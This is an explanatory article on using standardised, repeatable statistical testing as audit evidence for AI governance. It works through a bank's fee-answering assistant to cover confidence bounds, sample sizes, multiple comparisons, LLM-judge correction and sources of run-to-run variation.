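# Standardised, repeatable testing as audit evidence for the governance of AI systems

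## What does it mean to govern an AI system by repeatable testing?

Governing an AI system by repeatable testing means an organisation writes down what the system must do, tests it by a fixed procedure, judges the results by rules it set before anyone saw them, and keeps a record that someone else can check. The organisation may have built or bought the system, and may test it before release or at intervals while it is in use. An outsider should be able to trace the result back to the requirement, and run the test again if the result looks doubtful.

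Testing is only one part of governance. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives people confidence in the system. No test covers staff training, complaint handling or the choice of whether to use AI at all.

### A bank and its fee assistant

Suppose a bank buys access to a language model (a program that generates text) from an outside developer and uses it to build an assistant that answers customers' questions about fees, such as what an overdraft costs. The bank requires that at most 1% of the answers be wrong. This limit reflects how much harm from wrong answers the bank is willing to accept, so no test could have produced it, and another bank might reasonably choose a different one.

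The bank cannot test "at most 1% wrong" until it defines what counts as an answer, what counts as wrong, and which questions the 1% refers to. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring before they run any tests, and state what the definition leaves out. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

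The bank decides that an answer is wrong if a customer who relied on it would expect to pay a different amount from the one set by the fee schedule in force that day. An answer that gives the correct daily overdraft charge but omits the monthly cap is therefore wrong. A reply that passes the customer to a human adviser contains no fee, so the bank does not count it as an answer. (The bank would want a separate limit on such replies, because an assistant that passed everybody to an adviser would never be wrong.) The test uses questions that customers really ask, in their own wording, including misspellings. These choices give the bank a *criterion*, which is a requirement stated so that a test can show whether the assistant meets it.

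A *test item* is one question, task or case that the tester gives the system. In this example, it is one fee question together with the correct answer from the fee schedule. A *trial* is one run of one item. An item may have several trials, because the assistant may word its reply differently each time or even give a different fee. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. The *test record* is the full account of one test, from the plan to the decision.

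The bank's risk committee sets the 1% limit and decides whether the assistant may go live or stay live. A team of people who did not help build the assistant runs the test. The compliance department, which is responsible for seeing that the bank follows the law and its own rules, checks the record against the criterion, and an outside auditor may check it again. *Statement 26* already requires Australian government agencies to give testers and developers some independence from each other and to keep data for formal testing separate from development data. This separation matters because developers who know the test questions can tune the assistant to them, intentionally or not.

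### Audits and audit evidence

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition of the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general guide for auditors, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and determines how far the organisation fulfils the audit criteria. Those criteria can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy, which is the source of the bank's 1% limit. *Audit evidence* consists of verifiable records, statements of fact or other information relevant to the criteria. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to reach an audit finding of either conformity or nonconformity. When the criterion comes from a law or regulation, auditors use the terms compliance and non-compliance instead.

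Under that definition, evidence must be both relevant and verifiable. A dashboard that shows 99.4% of fee answers correct is relevant, but nobody can verify the number without the questions and answers behind it. A complete archive of the assistant's replies about branch opening hours is easy to verify but irrelevant to fees. ISO wrote its guidelines for management systems, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives, but it allows other uses if the auditors have the competence the subject needs. For the fee assistant, they would need to know some statistics and something about how language models go wrong.

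Financial auditors judge evidence by its quantity and by its quality, which means its relevance and reliability. *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, calls these sufficiency and appropriateness. An auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises and less corroboration as the quality improves, but collecting more of the same poor evidence does not make up for its quality. This mistake is easy to make in AI testing because another ten thousand trials may cost very little. If the test team's reference answers come from last year's fee schedule, the extra trials will give a more precise estimate of how often the system matches outdated fees, rather than how often it is right.

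Relevance depends partly on timing. A test in March is weak evidence about the assistant that customers use in July if the developer replaced the underlying model in June. PCAOB considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source than when it comes only from inside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand. Rerunning the bank's test, which auditors call *re-performance*, therefore gives an auditor stronger evidence than the bank's summary of it. Under the same standard, information that contradicts management's account is also audit evidence, so if forty customers complained in April that the assistant misquoted a fee, those complaints belong in the file with the passed test.

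### Who runs the test

Readers of a test result will want to know who ran the test and what they stood to gain. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, classifies testers by their relation to the thing being tested. First-party testers provide it. Second-party testers have a user's interest in it, typically as buyers. Third-party testers are independent of the provider and have no user's interest in it.

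An organisation's label depends on what is being tested, so one organisation can hold two labels. When the bank tests the language model it has bought, it is the second party and the model's developer is the first. When the bank tests the finished assistant that it offers to its own customers, it is the first party, even if its test team is separate from its programmers. If a consultancy tests the assistant on the bank's behalf and under the bank's control, ISO/IEC still classes the work as first-party. The phrase "externally tested" in a brochure can therefore describe first-party testing, so a careful reader will ask who controlled the tester.

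Regulators can be classed as second or third parties. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists them among second parties because they represent the interests of users, while ISO's auditing guidelines place statutory and regulatory audits in the third-party column. The label matters little in the bank's case, because most readers want to know whether the regulator answers to the bank, and a financial supervisor does not.

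In first-party testing, the bank's own team can see the assistant's instructions, its error logs and the drafts that never went live, and it can test before any customer suffers. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outside stakeholders and the public tend not to regard internal audits of AI as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and partly because they seldom share the results. Third-party testing is somewhat more credible. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, recommends it where a developer lacks the skills in-house or where regulation or the sensitivity of the use calls for an independent view. The paper also warns of risks to data privacy and reputation. For example, a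 fee assistant's logs contain customers' messages, which the bank cannot simply hand over to a third party.

### Where the practice comes from

Industries faced the problem of trusting somebody else's test long before AI. A builder who receives a laboratory's report on the strength of a concrete sample usually cannot check the work. Laboratory accreditation addresses this by having an authoritative body examine whether a laboratory is competent to carry out the tests it sells. Australia set up a national accreditation body in 1947, and the international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, dates from 1999. Among other things, the standard requires records full enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions close to the original ones. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance with a similar aim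 for the models that banks used to price loans or estimate losses. They asked banks to have people who neither developed nor used a model, and who had no stake in the verdict, validate it and keep checking its outputs against actual outcomes.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an internal audit that runs alongside an AI system's development. The auditors set the scope, map the people and processes involved, collect documents, test the system and then weigh the results against the risks before release. The audit is internal because outside auditors usually see a system only after its release, and without access to its internal documents. Singapore's government launched a testing toolkit, AI Verify, in 2022. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the toolkit combines a checklist of an organisation's processes with three technical tests and produces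 a standardised report. For applications built on language models, the foundation offers benchmarks and automated red-teaming, in which software tries to provoke bad outputs. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

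### Why one correct answer shows little

A conventional fee calculator follows rules that a programmer wrote. A tester can read the rules, try each one at its boundaries and, if the calculator passes, expect the same output for the same input tomorrow. Adel and colleagues point out that a machine learning model instead gets its behaviour from data, so many traditional software tests do not apply, and that it can in principle change its responses as it takes in new data.

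The fee assistant is difficult to test partly because language models commonly choose each next word with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer and, minutes later, a wrong one. There is also no fixed list of inputs to test, because customers can ask about the overdraft charge in thousands of ways, some of which include a second question or a false assumption about their account. If an employee asks one question and gets the right fee, that result is almost as likely from an assistant that errs once in ten answers as from one that errs once in a hundred. *Statement 26* advises Australian agencies that one run of a test case may not be enough to decide success or failure, and that testers may have to repeat it and set thresholds.

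Repeated trials also show what kind of unreliability a system has. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, from February 2026, drew on results from 22 language models. A group of these models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, results for any one question were more consistent across trials, and more of the variation was between questions. On the logic problems, a model was more likely to get the same question right on one trial and wrong on the next. This difference would matter to the bank, because an assistant that always misquotes the foreign-cash fee needs a correction to that one fee, whereas occasional errors across every fee point to a problem with the assistant as a whole.

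NIST also separates two quantities that are easy to confuse when there is only a single score. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it carries more uncertainty because the benchmark contains only some of them. The bank's criterion concerns the wider population. The risk committee cares about the assistant's test results only as a guide to how it does with customers, so it matters how the test team picks its items. When a financial auditor selects items because they look suspicious or have a history of error, PCAOB does not allow the auditor to apply the results to the whole population. Similarly, a test built from old complaints would be a poor way to estimate the assistant's error rate, although it would be useful for finding faults.

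### Repeatability and reproducibility

If an AI system's outputs vary, its test results will vary too, and measurement science has terms for describing that variation. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines *precision* as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under stated conditions. *Repeatability* is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. *Reproducibility* is precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

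For the bank, repeatability is how closely two results agree when the test team runs the same items twice in an afternoon on the same version of the assistant. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when an outside laboratory runs the test with its own staff and software, or when the bank moves the assistant to another provider's computers. Readers learn little from a bare statement that a result "reproduces", because the laboratory may have changed everything or only the person running the test.

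ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* treats repeatability and reproducibility as the two extremes of precision, where results should vary least and most respectively, with intermediate cases between them. The standard covers only results on a continuous scale, such as length or concentration. Marking a single AI answer right or wrong does not produce such a result, and an error rate over many answers is closer but not a perfect fit. The standard's terms therefore apply to AI testing more easily than its formulas do.

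ISO warns that the gap between a test result and a specified value may be no larger than random error could produce, in which case the test has not established a real deviation. This warning applies in full to the bank's assistant, whose specified value is 1% of answers wrong. If the test team finds an error rate slightly above or below 1%, the assistant's true rate may be on the other side of the limit. The risk committee has to choose, before it sees any results, whether it would rather risk failing an assistant that meets the limit or passing one that exceeds it.

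## How does a statistical test turn AI outputs into a compliance finding?

The bank's 1% limit covers every fee question customers will ask, but the test team sees only a sample of them. In a statistical test, the team counts the failures in the sample, calculates the highest true failure rate that would not make that count surprising, and compares that rate with the limit.

### What the bank estimates, and from which questions

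The bank wants to know how likely the assistant is to wrongly answer a fee question picked at random from those customers ask. The team needs a list of questions to pick from, which before launch could be the last few months of fee questions from the call centre and online chat. If a third of those are about overdrafts, about a third of the sample will be too. The sample should reflect this mix because the limit is on the share of all answers that are wrong.

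Customers often ask several related questions in a row, so the team picks conversations at random, takes one fee question from each, and puts it to the assistant once. Some questions are much harder than others, but before the draw each item in the sample has the same chance of failing, equal to the true failure rate. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

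The team also needs rules for awkward cases. Replies that pass the customer to an adviser do not count as answers, so if one reply in ten does this, the team must ask about 700 questions to get 628 answers. The team should decide before the test whether a blank reply counts as a failure, because afterwards somebody will have a reason to prefer one outcome. We assume for now that people mark the answers against the fee schedule without mistakes.

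### The confidence bound and the decision rule

If the assistant's true failure rate were exactly 1%, it would get one item right with probability 0.99, and 299 in a row with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. At any higher failure rate, 299 correct answers in a row would be even less likely. With 298 items, the probability at a 1% failure rate is slightly above 5%, so 299 is the smallest number of items that can show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets the limit.

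The same reasoning works when some items fail. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, upper *confidence bound* is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen only 5% of the time. With no failures in n items, it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With one failure, the bank needs 473 items to bring the bound down to 1%, and with two it needs 628.

The 95% means that if the bank ran many such tests, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of them. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same bound for false alarms by software that detects AI-written text, and warns that the bound does not give a probability for the true rate or predict zero errors. A pass therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that the assistant complies.

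The assistant passes if the upper bound is no higher than 1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which software that reads financial documents may work without human review only if the bound for each kind of critical error is within the rate its owner tolerates. Tighter limits require more test items, and a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 items without a failure.

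Suppose the assistant gets two answers wrong out of 500. The observed rate is 0.4%, well under the limit, but the upper bound is about 1.25%, so the test has not shown that the assistant meets the criterion. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 1% would get two or fewer answers wrong about 12% of the time.

The test has not shown that the assistant breaches the limit either. By the same 5% standard, the bank would need at least ten failures in 500 to conclude that the true rate is above 1%. With 500 items, zero or one failure is a pass, ten or more show a breach, and two to nine are inconclusive. The bank has to decide beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive. If its rule is that the assistant stays offline until a test shows it meets the limit, two failures in 500 keep it offline. The compliance department should still record this result as "not shown to meet the limit"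 rather than "over the limit", because the two findings require different next steps.

### Two kinds of error

The 5% caps the chance of passing an assistant that is over the limit, but not the chance of failing a good one. Manufacturers face the same problem when they accept or reject a batch of parts after inspecting a sample. NIST's handbook of engineering statistics describes an acceptance plan by its sample size and the number of defects allowed. It calls the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk.

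In the bank's case, the project team bears the first risk and customers bear the second. The table shows how often the assistant would pass under each of four plans at different true failure rates.

| Items | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.2% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 39% | 5% |
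| 1,941 | 12 | over 99% | 82% | 5% |

All four plans protect customers equally well, but they differ in how often a good assistant passes. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 628-item plan only about 39% of the time. A test's *power* is the chance that it passes a system that deserves to pass, and a bank that wants 80% power at a true rate of 0.5% needs roughly 1,900 items. At two minutes per answer, marking 1,941 answers takes a person about 65 hours. That is not much work for a bank, but it may be far more than the bank has scheduled.

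The 299-item plan looks strict because it allows no failures, and it needs relatively few test items. Its drawback is that the assistant has a good chance of passing only if its true failure rate is far below 1%. A team that does not know this may see one failure, conclude that the assistant is bad and spend a month fixing it when it was fine.

"Type I error" can have opposite meanings, so readers should check which one a report uses. In NIST's handbook, it means rejecting a good batch. In *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), it means certifying a bad language model, because the test starts by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit and certifies the model only if the data provide enough evidence against that assumption. It is therefore safer to write "chance of passing a bad system".

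### A fixed benchmark and the wider population

The calculations so far treat the items as a sample from a much larger set of questions. For many published benchmark scores, it is unclear whether the items are meant to be treated that way. NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of calculating both. It uses the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages).

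The simplest method averages the scores and calculates the margin of error from how much they vary across questions. NIST reports that, for GPQA-Diamond, this gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. The extra width allows for the choice of questions, which is irrelevant when only the benchmark's own questions matter. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark may therefore not be enough to establish which is better on similar questions in general.

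Keller and colleagues also used generalised linear mixed models, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty. These models treat the difficulties as random draws from a wider range of possible questions, so they can estimate performance on questions that were not in the test. They can also include several trials of one question without counting them as separate questions.

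On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than the simpler methods but required more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. Their difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 AI models, and that the question writers' own difficulty labels had little relation to which questions the AI models got wrong. This could mean that different questions are hard for people and AI models, or that the labels are poor.

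Counting failures over one trial per question is probably a better basis for the bank's pass or fail decision than a mixed model, because it needs fewer assumptions. If an assistant gets five answers in a thousand wrong, there are very few failures from which to estimate how difficult each question is, so a mixed model's result would depend heavily on its assumptions. The bank could still fit one afterwards to see whether the errors cluster on particular fees.

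### Repeated trials are not new items

Asking 300 separately drawn questions can give much stronger evidence than asking 30 questions ten times each. Suppose the assistant always gets the same 3% of customers' questions wrong, which is three times the limit, and always gets the rest right. It would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of answering 300 separately drawn questions without a failure. With 30 questions asked ten times each, that chance is about 40%, because the test finds no failure whenever none of the 30 comes from that 3%. The other 270 trials add no information, because each repeats an answer the team already has.

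Real systems are less extreme, and repeats do help when answers vary between trials. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which question difficulty is spread evenly. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises averaging the trials for each question first, then calculating the margin of error across questions.

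Different questions can also overlap, for example when a test team writes ten fee templates and fills each with ten different account types and amounts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this overlap on a school mathematics benchmark built in the same way. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual formula still gave 95% intervals about as wide as before, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

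Survey statisticians summarise this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Qiu's pilot data, ρ was 0.74. With ten items per template, the design effect is about 7.7, so 100 problems give roughly as much information as 13 independent ones.

The penalty depends on ρ, which can be small. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 software projects, and found that tasks from the same project were only slightly more alike than tasks from different ones. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 picked at random. Miller found a similar range on reading tests with several questions per passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the margin of error on one test and raised it by a tenth on another.

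A badly grouped test is hard to repair afterwards. A common correction resamples whole groups to see how much the score varies, but with very few groups there is almost nothing to resample. When Qiu applied it to SWE-bench tests drawn from a single project, the nominal 95% intervals never contained the true score. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results on other systems, which worked well for scores based on single attempts. The bank can avoid most of the problem by taking one question from each of many conversations.

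### The shortcut formula

Most spreadsheets calculate a margin of error from the normal distribution, or bell curve. For two failures in 500, this method gives an upper bound of 0.86%, so the assistant passes. The exact bound, as above, is 1.25%, so the assistant does not pass. A bank that used the normal formula with 500 items would approve an assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 1% about 12% of the time, while believing the chance was 5%.

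When a test records no failures, the normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero. An assistant that answered all 50 questions correctly would appear certain to have a failure rate of 0%, but the exact upper bound is 5.8%.

Miller recommended the normal formula in 2024, a clear improvement at a time when most published scores on question-and-answer benchmarks had no margin of error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true scores and between 3 and 100 questions each. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

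For a low failure rate, the number of failures matters more than the number of items. Two failures are very few, even in a test of 500 items. At 1,941 items the shortcut makes little difference, allowing 13 failures where the exact method allows 12.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one because they find exact intervals wider than necessary. For two failures in 500, the Wilson upper bound is 1.20%, so the finding would not change. The exact method's advantage for a compliance decision is that the chance of wrongly passing a system never exceeds the stated 5% when the method's assumptions hold. With the Wilson method, that chance is close to 5% on average but can exceed it. The bank should name its chosen method in its plan, because some results will pass under one method and fail under another.

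### Twenty criteria at once

The bank will also have limits on other errors, such as revealing account details or recommending unsuitable products. Suppose it monitors twenty limits and raises an alarm whenever a system exactly at the limit would produce such a result no more than 5% of the time. If the assistant is exactly at all twenty limits and the tests are independent, the chance of no alarm is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

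The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then gets 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5% even if the tests are related. The same correction applies if the bank wants to publish twenty separate passes and be 95% confident that all of them are right. A run with no errors would then need 597 items per criterion, up from 299. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses this method to certify two error rates at once, giving each an exact bound and half of the permitted error.

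No correction is necessary if the assistant may go live only after passing all twenty tests. An assistant that breaches one limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. However, a compliant assistant becomes more likely to fail at least one test. An assistant at half the limit on every criterion would pass each 1,941-item test 82% of the time, but would pass all twenty independent tests only about 2% of the time. A long list of mandatory tests therefore needs much larger samples, or the bank will reject nearly every assistant.

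Trying many versions causes the same problem less visibly. If the developers write twenty sets of instructions for the assistant, test them all and keep one that passes, they have had twenty chances to pass by luck. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) does a similar search over settings that determine when a smaller model may decide without a larger one, and applies the Bonferroni correction to every setting it considers. The bank could also choose a version using one set of questions and run the official test on another.

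Bonferroni can be too cautious when the aim is to find faults. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised, and so misses fewer real problems. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to a list of main tests and reported the remaining analyses as exploratory. An auditor can use that division only if the list was written before the results were known.

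### Stopping early

Suppose the team plans to test 299 items and sees one failure. Because 473 items with one failure would also be a pass, the team keeps testing. After a second failure, it continues to 628. Each of these plans alone has a 5% chance of passing an assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, but giving the assistant all three chances raises its overall chance of passing to 9.3%. Extending the test again would raise it further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who repeats an ordinary significance test after every new result is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if there is no real effect.

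Some methods let the tester check the results continuously. One treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that the failure rate is 1% or more. The tester starts with £1 of imaginary money and sets odds under which, if the claim is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. If the tester bets on a true rate of 0.2%, each right answer multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99 and each wrong one by 0.2. The assistant passes when the money reaches £20, which takes 373 items with no failures, 574 with one or 775 with two. That is about a quarter more items than the fixed plans need, but the tester can stop at any point.

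*CELEUS* (2026) uses this family of methods to evaluate language models until the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the conclusion depends on the data and prior beliefs, not on why testing stopped. This approach requires the items to come in random order. It also produces a different kind of conclusion, the probability of a failure rate given those prior beliefs, which does not limit how often the bank would wrongly pass an assistant.

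None of this helps if the team chooses its next question by looking for weak spots. Such a search, like a test built from old complaints, cannot estimate average performance. Zhou and colleagues find that the search can still show that a sizeable group of questions has too many failures, sometimes after as few as 20 observations. If it finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the searcher is.

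### When a language model does the scoring

Marking 1,941 answers by hand takes 65 hours, so the bank will want to use an *LLM judge*, a language model that compares each answer with the fee schedule. The judge will make mistakes. Suppose it flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.5%, 500 out of 100,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 450 of them. It also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 right answers. The reported failure rate is therefore 2.44%, nearly five times the true one, and more than four in five flags are mistaken.

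Since the direction of the error is known, the bank can correct for it:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this case, the estimated true rate is (2.44% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 0.5%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Feng and colleagues apply the same relation to the limit. With this judge, a true rate of 1% would appear as 2.88%, so the bank has to compare the judge's figure with 2.88%, not 1%.

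The judge would now flag 2.44% of answers from an assistant at half the limit and 2.88% from one at the limit, so the bank must know the false-flag rate very accurately to tell them apart. It can estimate this rate by having people grade some of the answers the judge has graded. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 500 answers that people have found to be right. The estimate is then 2%, but the true rate could easily be 1% or 3%. If the judge flagged 2.44% of the assistant's answers, the corrected failure rate would be about 1.6% with a false-flag rate of 1%, and −0.6%, which is impossible, with a rate of 3%.

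Correcting a measured rate can produce an impossible result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the correction was based partly on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the sample of test items and the sample of human labels. Adding test items reduces only the first, so even an unlimited number would leave the uncertainty from the human labels. If the bank ran a million questions through this judge, it would have a precise estimate of the share the judge flags (2.44%), but the uncertainty from the human labels would be unchanged.

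Lee and colleagues ask when a judge is worth using, given that the people who check it could mark the test answers instead. A judge helps most when about half of the answers are wrong, and the bank's case is close to the worst possible. At a true rate of 0.5%, the corrected estimate using this judge has about five times the variance of an estimate from the same number of human labels alone, even if the judge marks unlimited answers. For a pass or fail decision at 1%, the bank would do better to ignore the judge and have people mark the answers.

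The bank could also have people check only the answers that the judge flags, about 47 out of 1,941, or an hour and a half of work. This removes the false flags but not the wrong answers the judge missed, so the bank would need a stricter limit to allow for them and good evidence for the 90% catch rate. Collecting that evidence is slow because wrong answers are rare. The team could plant some, but planted errors may be easier for the judge to detect than real ones.

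A judge's error rates can also change with the system it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge by its catch rate minus its false-flag rate. The bank's judge scores 0.88 on this measure. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers but 0.09 when marking another's, which is little better than guessing. Reusing one model's correction for the other could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that made this wrong result look conclusive. The bank therefore needs new human labels when it changes the underlying model, even if it keeps the same judge.

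Judges that give marks out of five or ten have a related problem, because each may favour the style of particular systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgments to measure reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge, reliability rises as items are added but levels off below 1, because the same preferences affect every score. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the ceiling was 0.80 for a typical current judge and 0.60 when the pool included weaker and older ones. In one comparison, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.99, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

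Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that majority votes by panels of 5 to 17 judges were wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the benchmark. They warn that judges with similar training can agree for the same wrong reason. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated three judges that gave longer texts higher marks than people did. The judges' scores were consistent from run to run, and their combined score agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The bias became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between the judges' and the humans' marks with the length of each text.

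## Will the same test give the same result twice?

The calculations so far assume that the test stays the same from one run to the next. If the bank's team asks the assistant the same 1,941 questions on Monday and again on Thursday, or an auditor asks them from another office, the number of wrong answers will probably change a little and may change a lot. The causes range from randomness in the model to the software that marks the answers.

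### Where the variation comes from

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software around it then picks one at random, choosing more likely words more often. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks less likely words. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely word, the same question often gets different answers across repeated runs.

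Rounding can make the same test give different results. Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps can change the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The same question may therefore produce slightly different probabilities for the next word at a busy hour than at a quiet one. If two words are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model chooses. The rest of the answer may then change too, because the model builds on the words it has already produced.

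In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of server load by repeatedly sending the same 100 requests to a self-hosted model. Each request asked the model to rank ten solutions to a problem. Excluding malformed replies, two passes through the requests agreed on 98.7% of rankings when the server was quiet, but on only 89.3% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. The server was running software designed to make results independent of batch size, but the software did not fully prevent the variation.

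Different chips also split sums differently. *Quantisation*, storing the model's internal numbers with fewer digits to save memory, causes a larger change. Several providers may offer the same open model, some quantised and some not, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the model's capabilities can differ materially between providers. Providers can also make mistakes, such as formatting the conversation in a way the model was not trained on.

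The model may change as well. Some model names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version without telling the bank. A dated name is safer, but it fixes only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The provider can still change the software that runs the model.

The test team also introduces variation through its prompt template, the standard text it puts around each question, and through its scoring software. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, compared two common ways of presenting the same multiple-choice science questions. One model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 56.7% with the first and 81.3% with the second. The score of an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, so no single correction could have made the two formats comparable. Those models are long out of date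 and newer ones may be less sensitive, but a team that changes its template will probably still need a new baseline.

### How a gauge study works

A *gauge repeatability and reproducibility study* is a standard way for manufacturers to find out how much of the variation in their measurements comes from the measuring. Several inspectors each measure the same set of parts several times, without knowing their earlier readings. A common design has ten parts, three inspectors, and two or three readings of each part by each inspector. Differences between one inspector's readings of the same part show repeatability, differences between inspectors show reproducibility, and the remaining variation is real variation between parts.

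The bank wants to pass or fail a whole assistant, so its "parts" should be several versions of the assistant, including some it expects to perform poorly. Its "inspectors" could be different test teams or different *endpoints*, the internet addresses where providers offer a model. Each reading is the number of wrong answers to one fixed set of questions.

The table gives an invented example with three versions, three endpoints and two runs of the same 1,000 questions in each combination.

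| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Endpoint A | Endpoint B | Endpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 9, 7 |
| Version 2 | 9, 5 | 8, 8 | 11, 13 |
| Version 3 | 13, 15 | 16, 14 | 19, 19 |

The team splits the variance in three steps:

1. It calculates the variance between the two runs in each cell and averages over the nine cells. The result, 2, is the repeatability variance.
2. It averages each column, which gives 8, 9 and 13. The variance of these averages is 7. Run-to-run noise accounts for about 0.3 of that, so the endpoints contribute about 6.7.
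3. It does the same for the rows, whose averages are 5, 9 and 16, and finds that real differences between versions contribute about 30.7.

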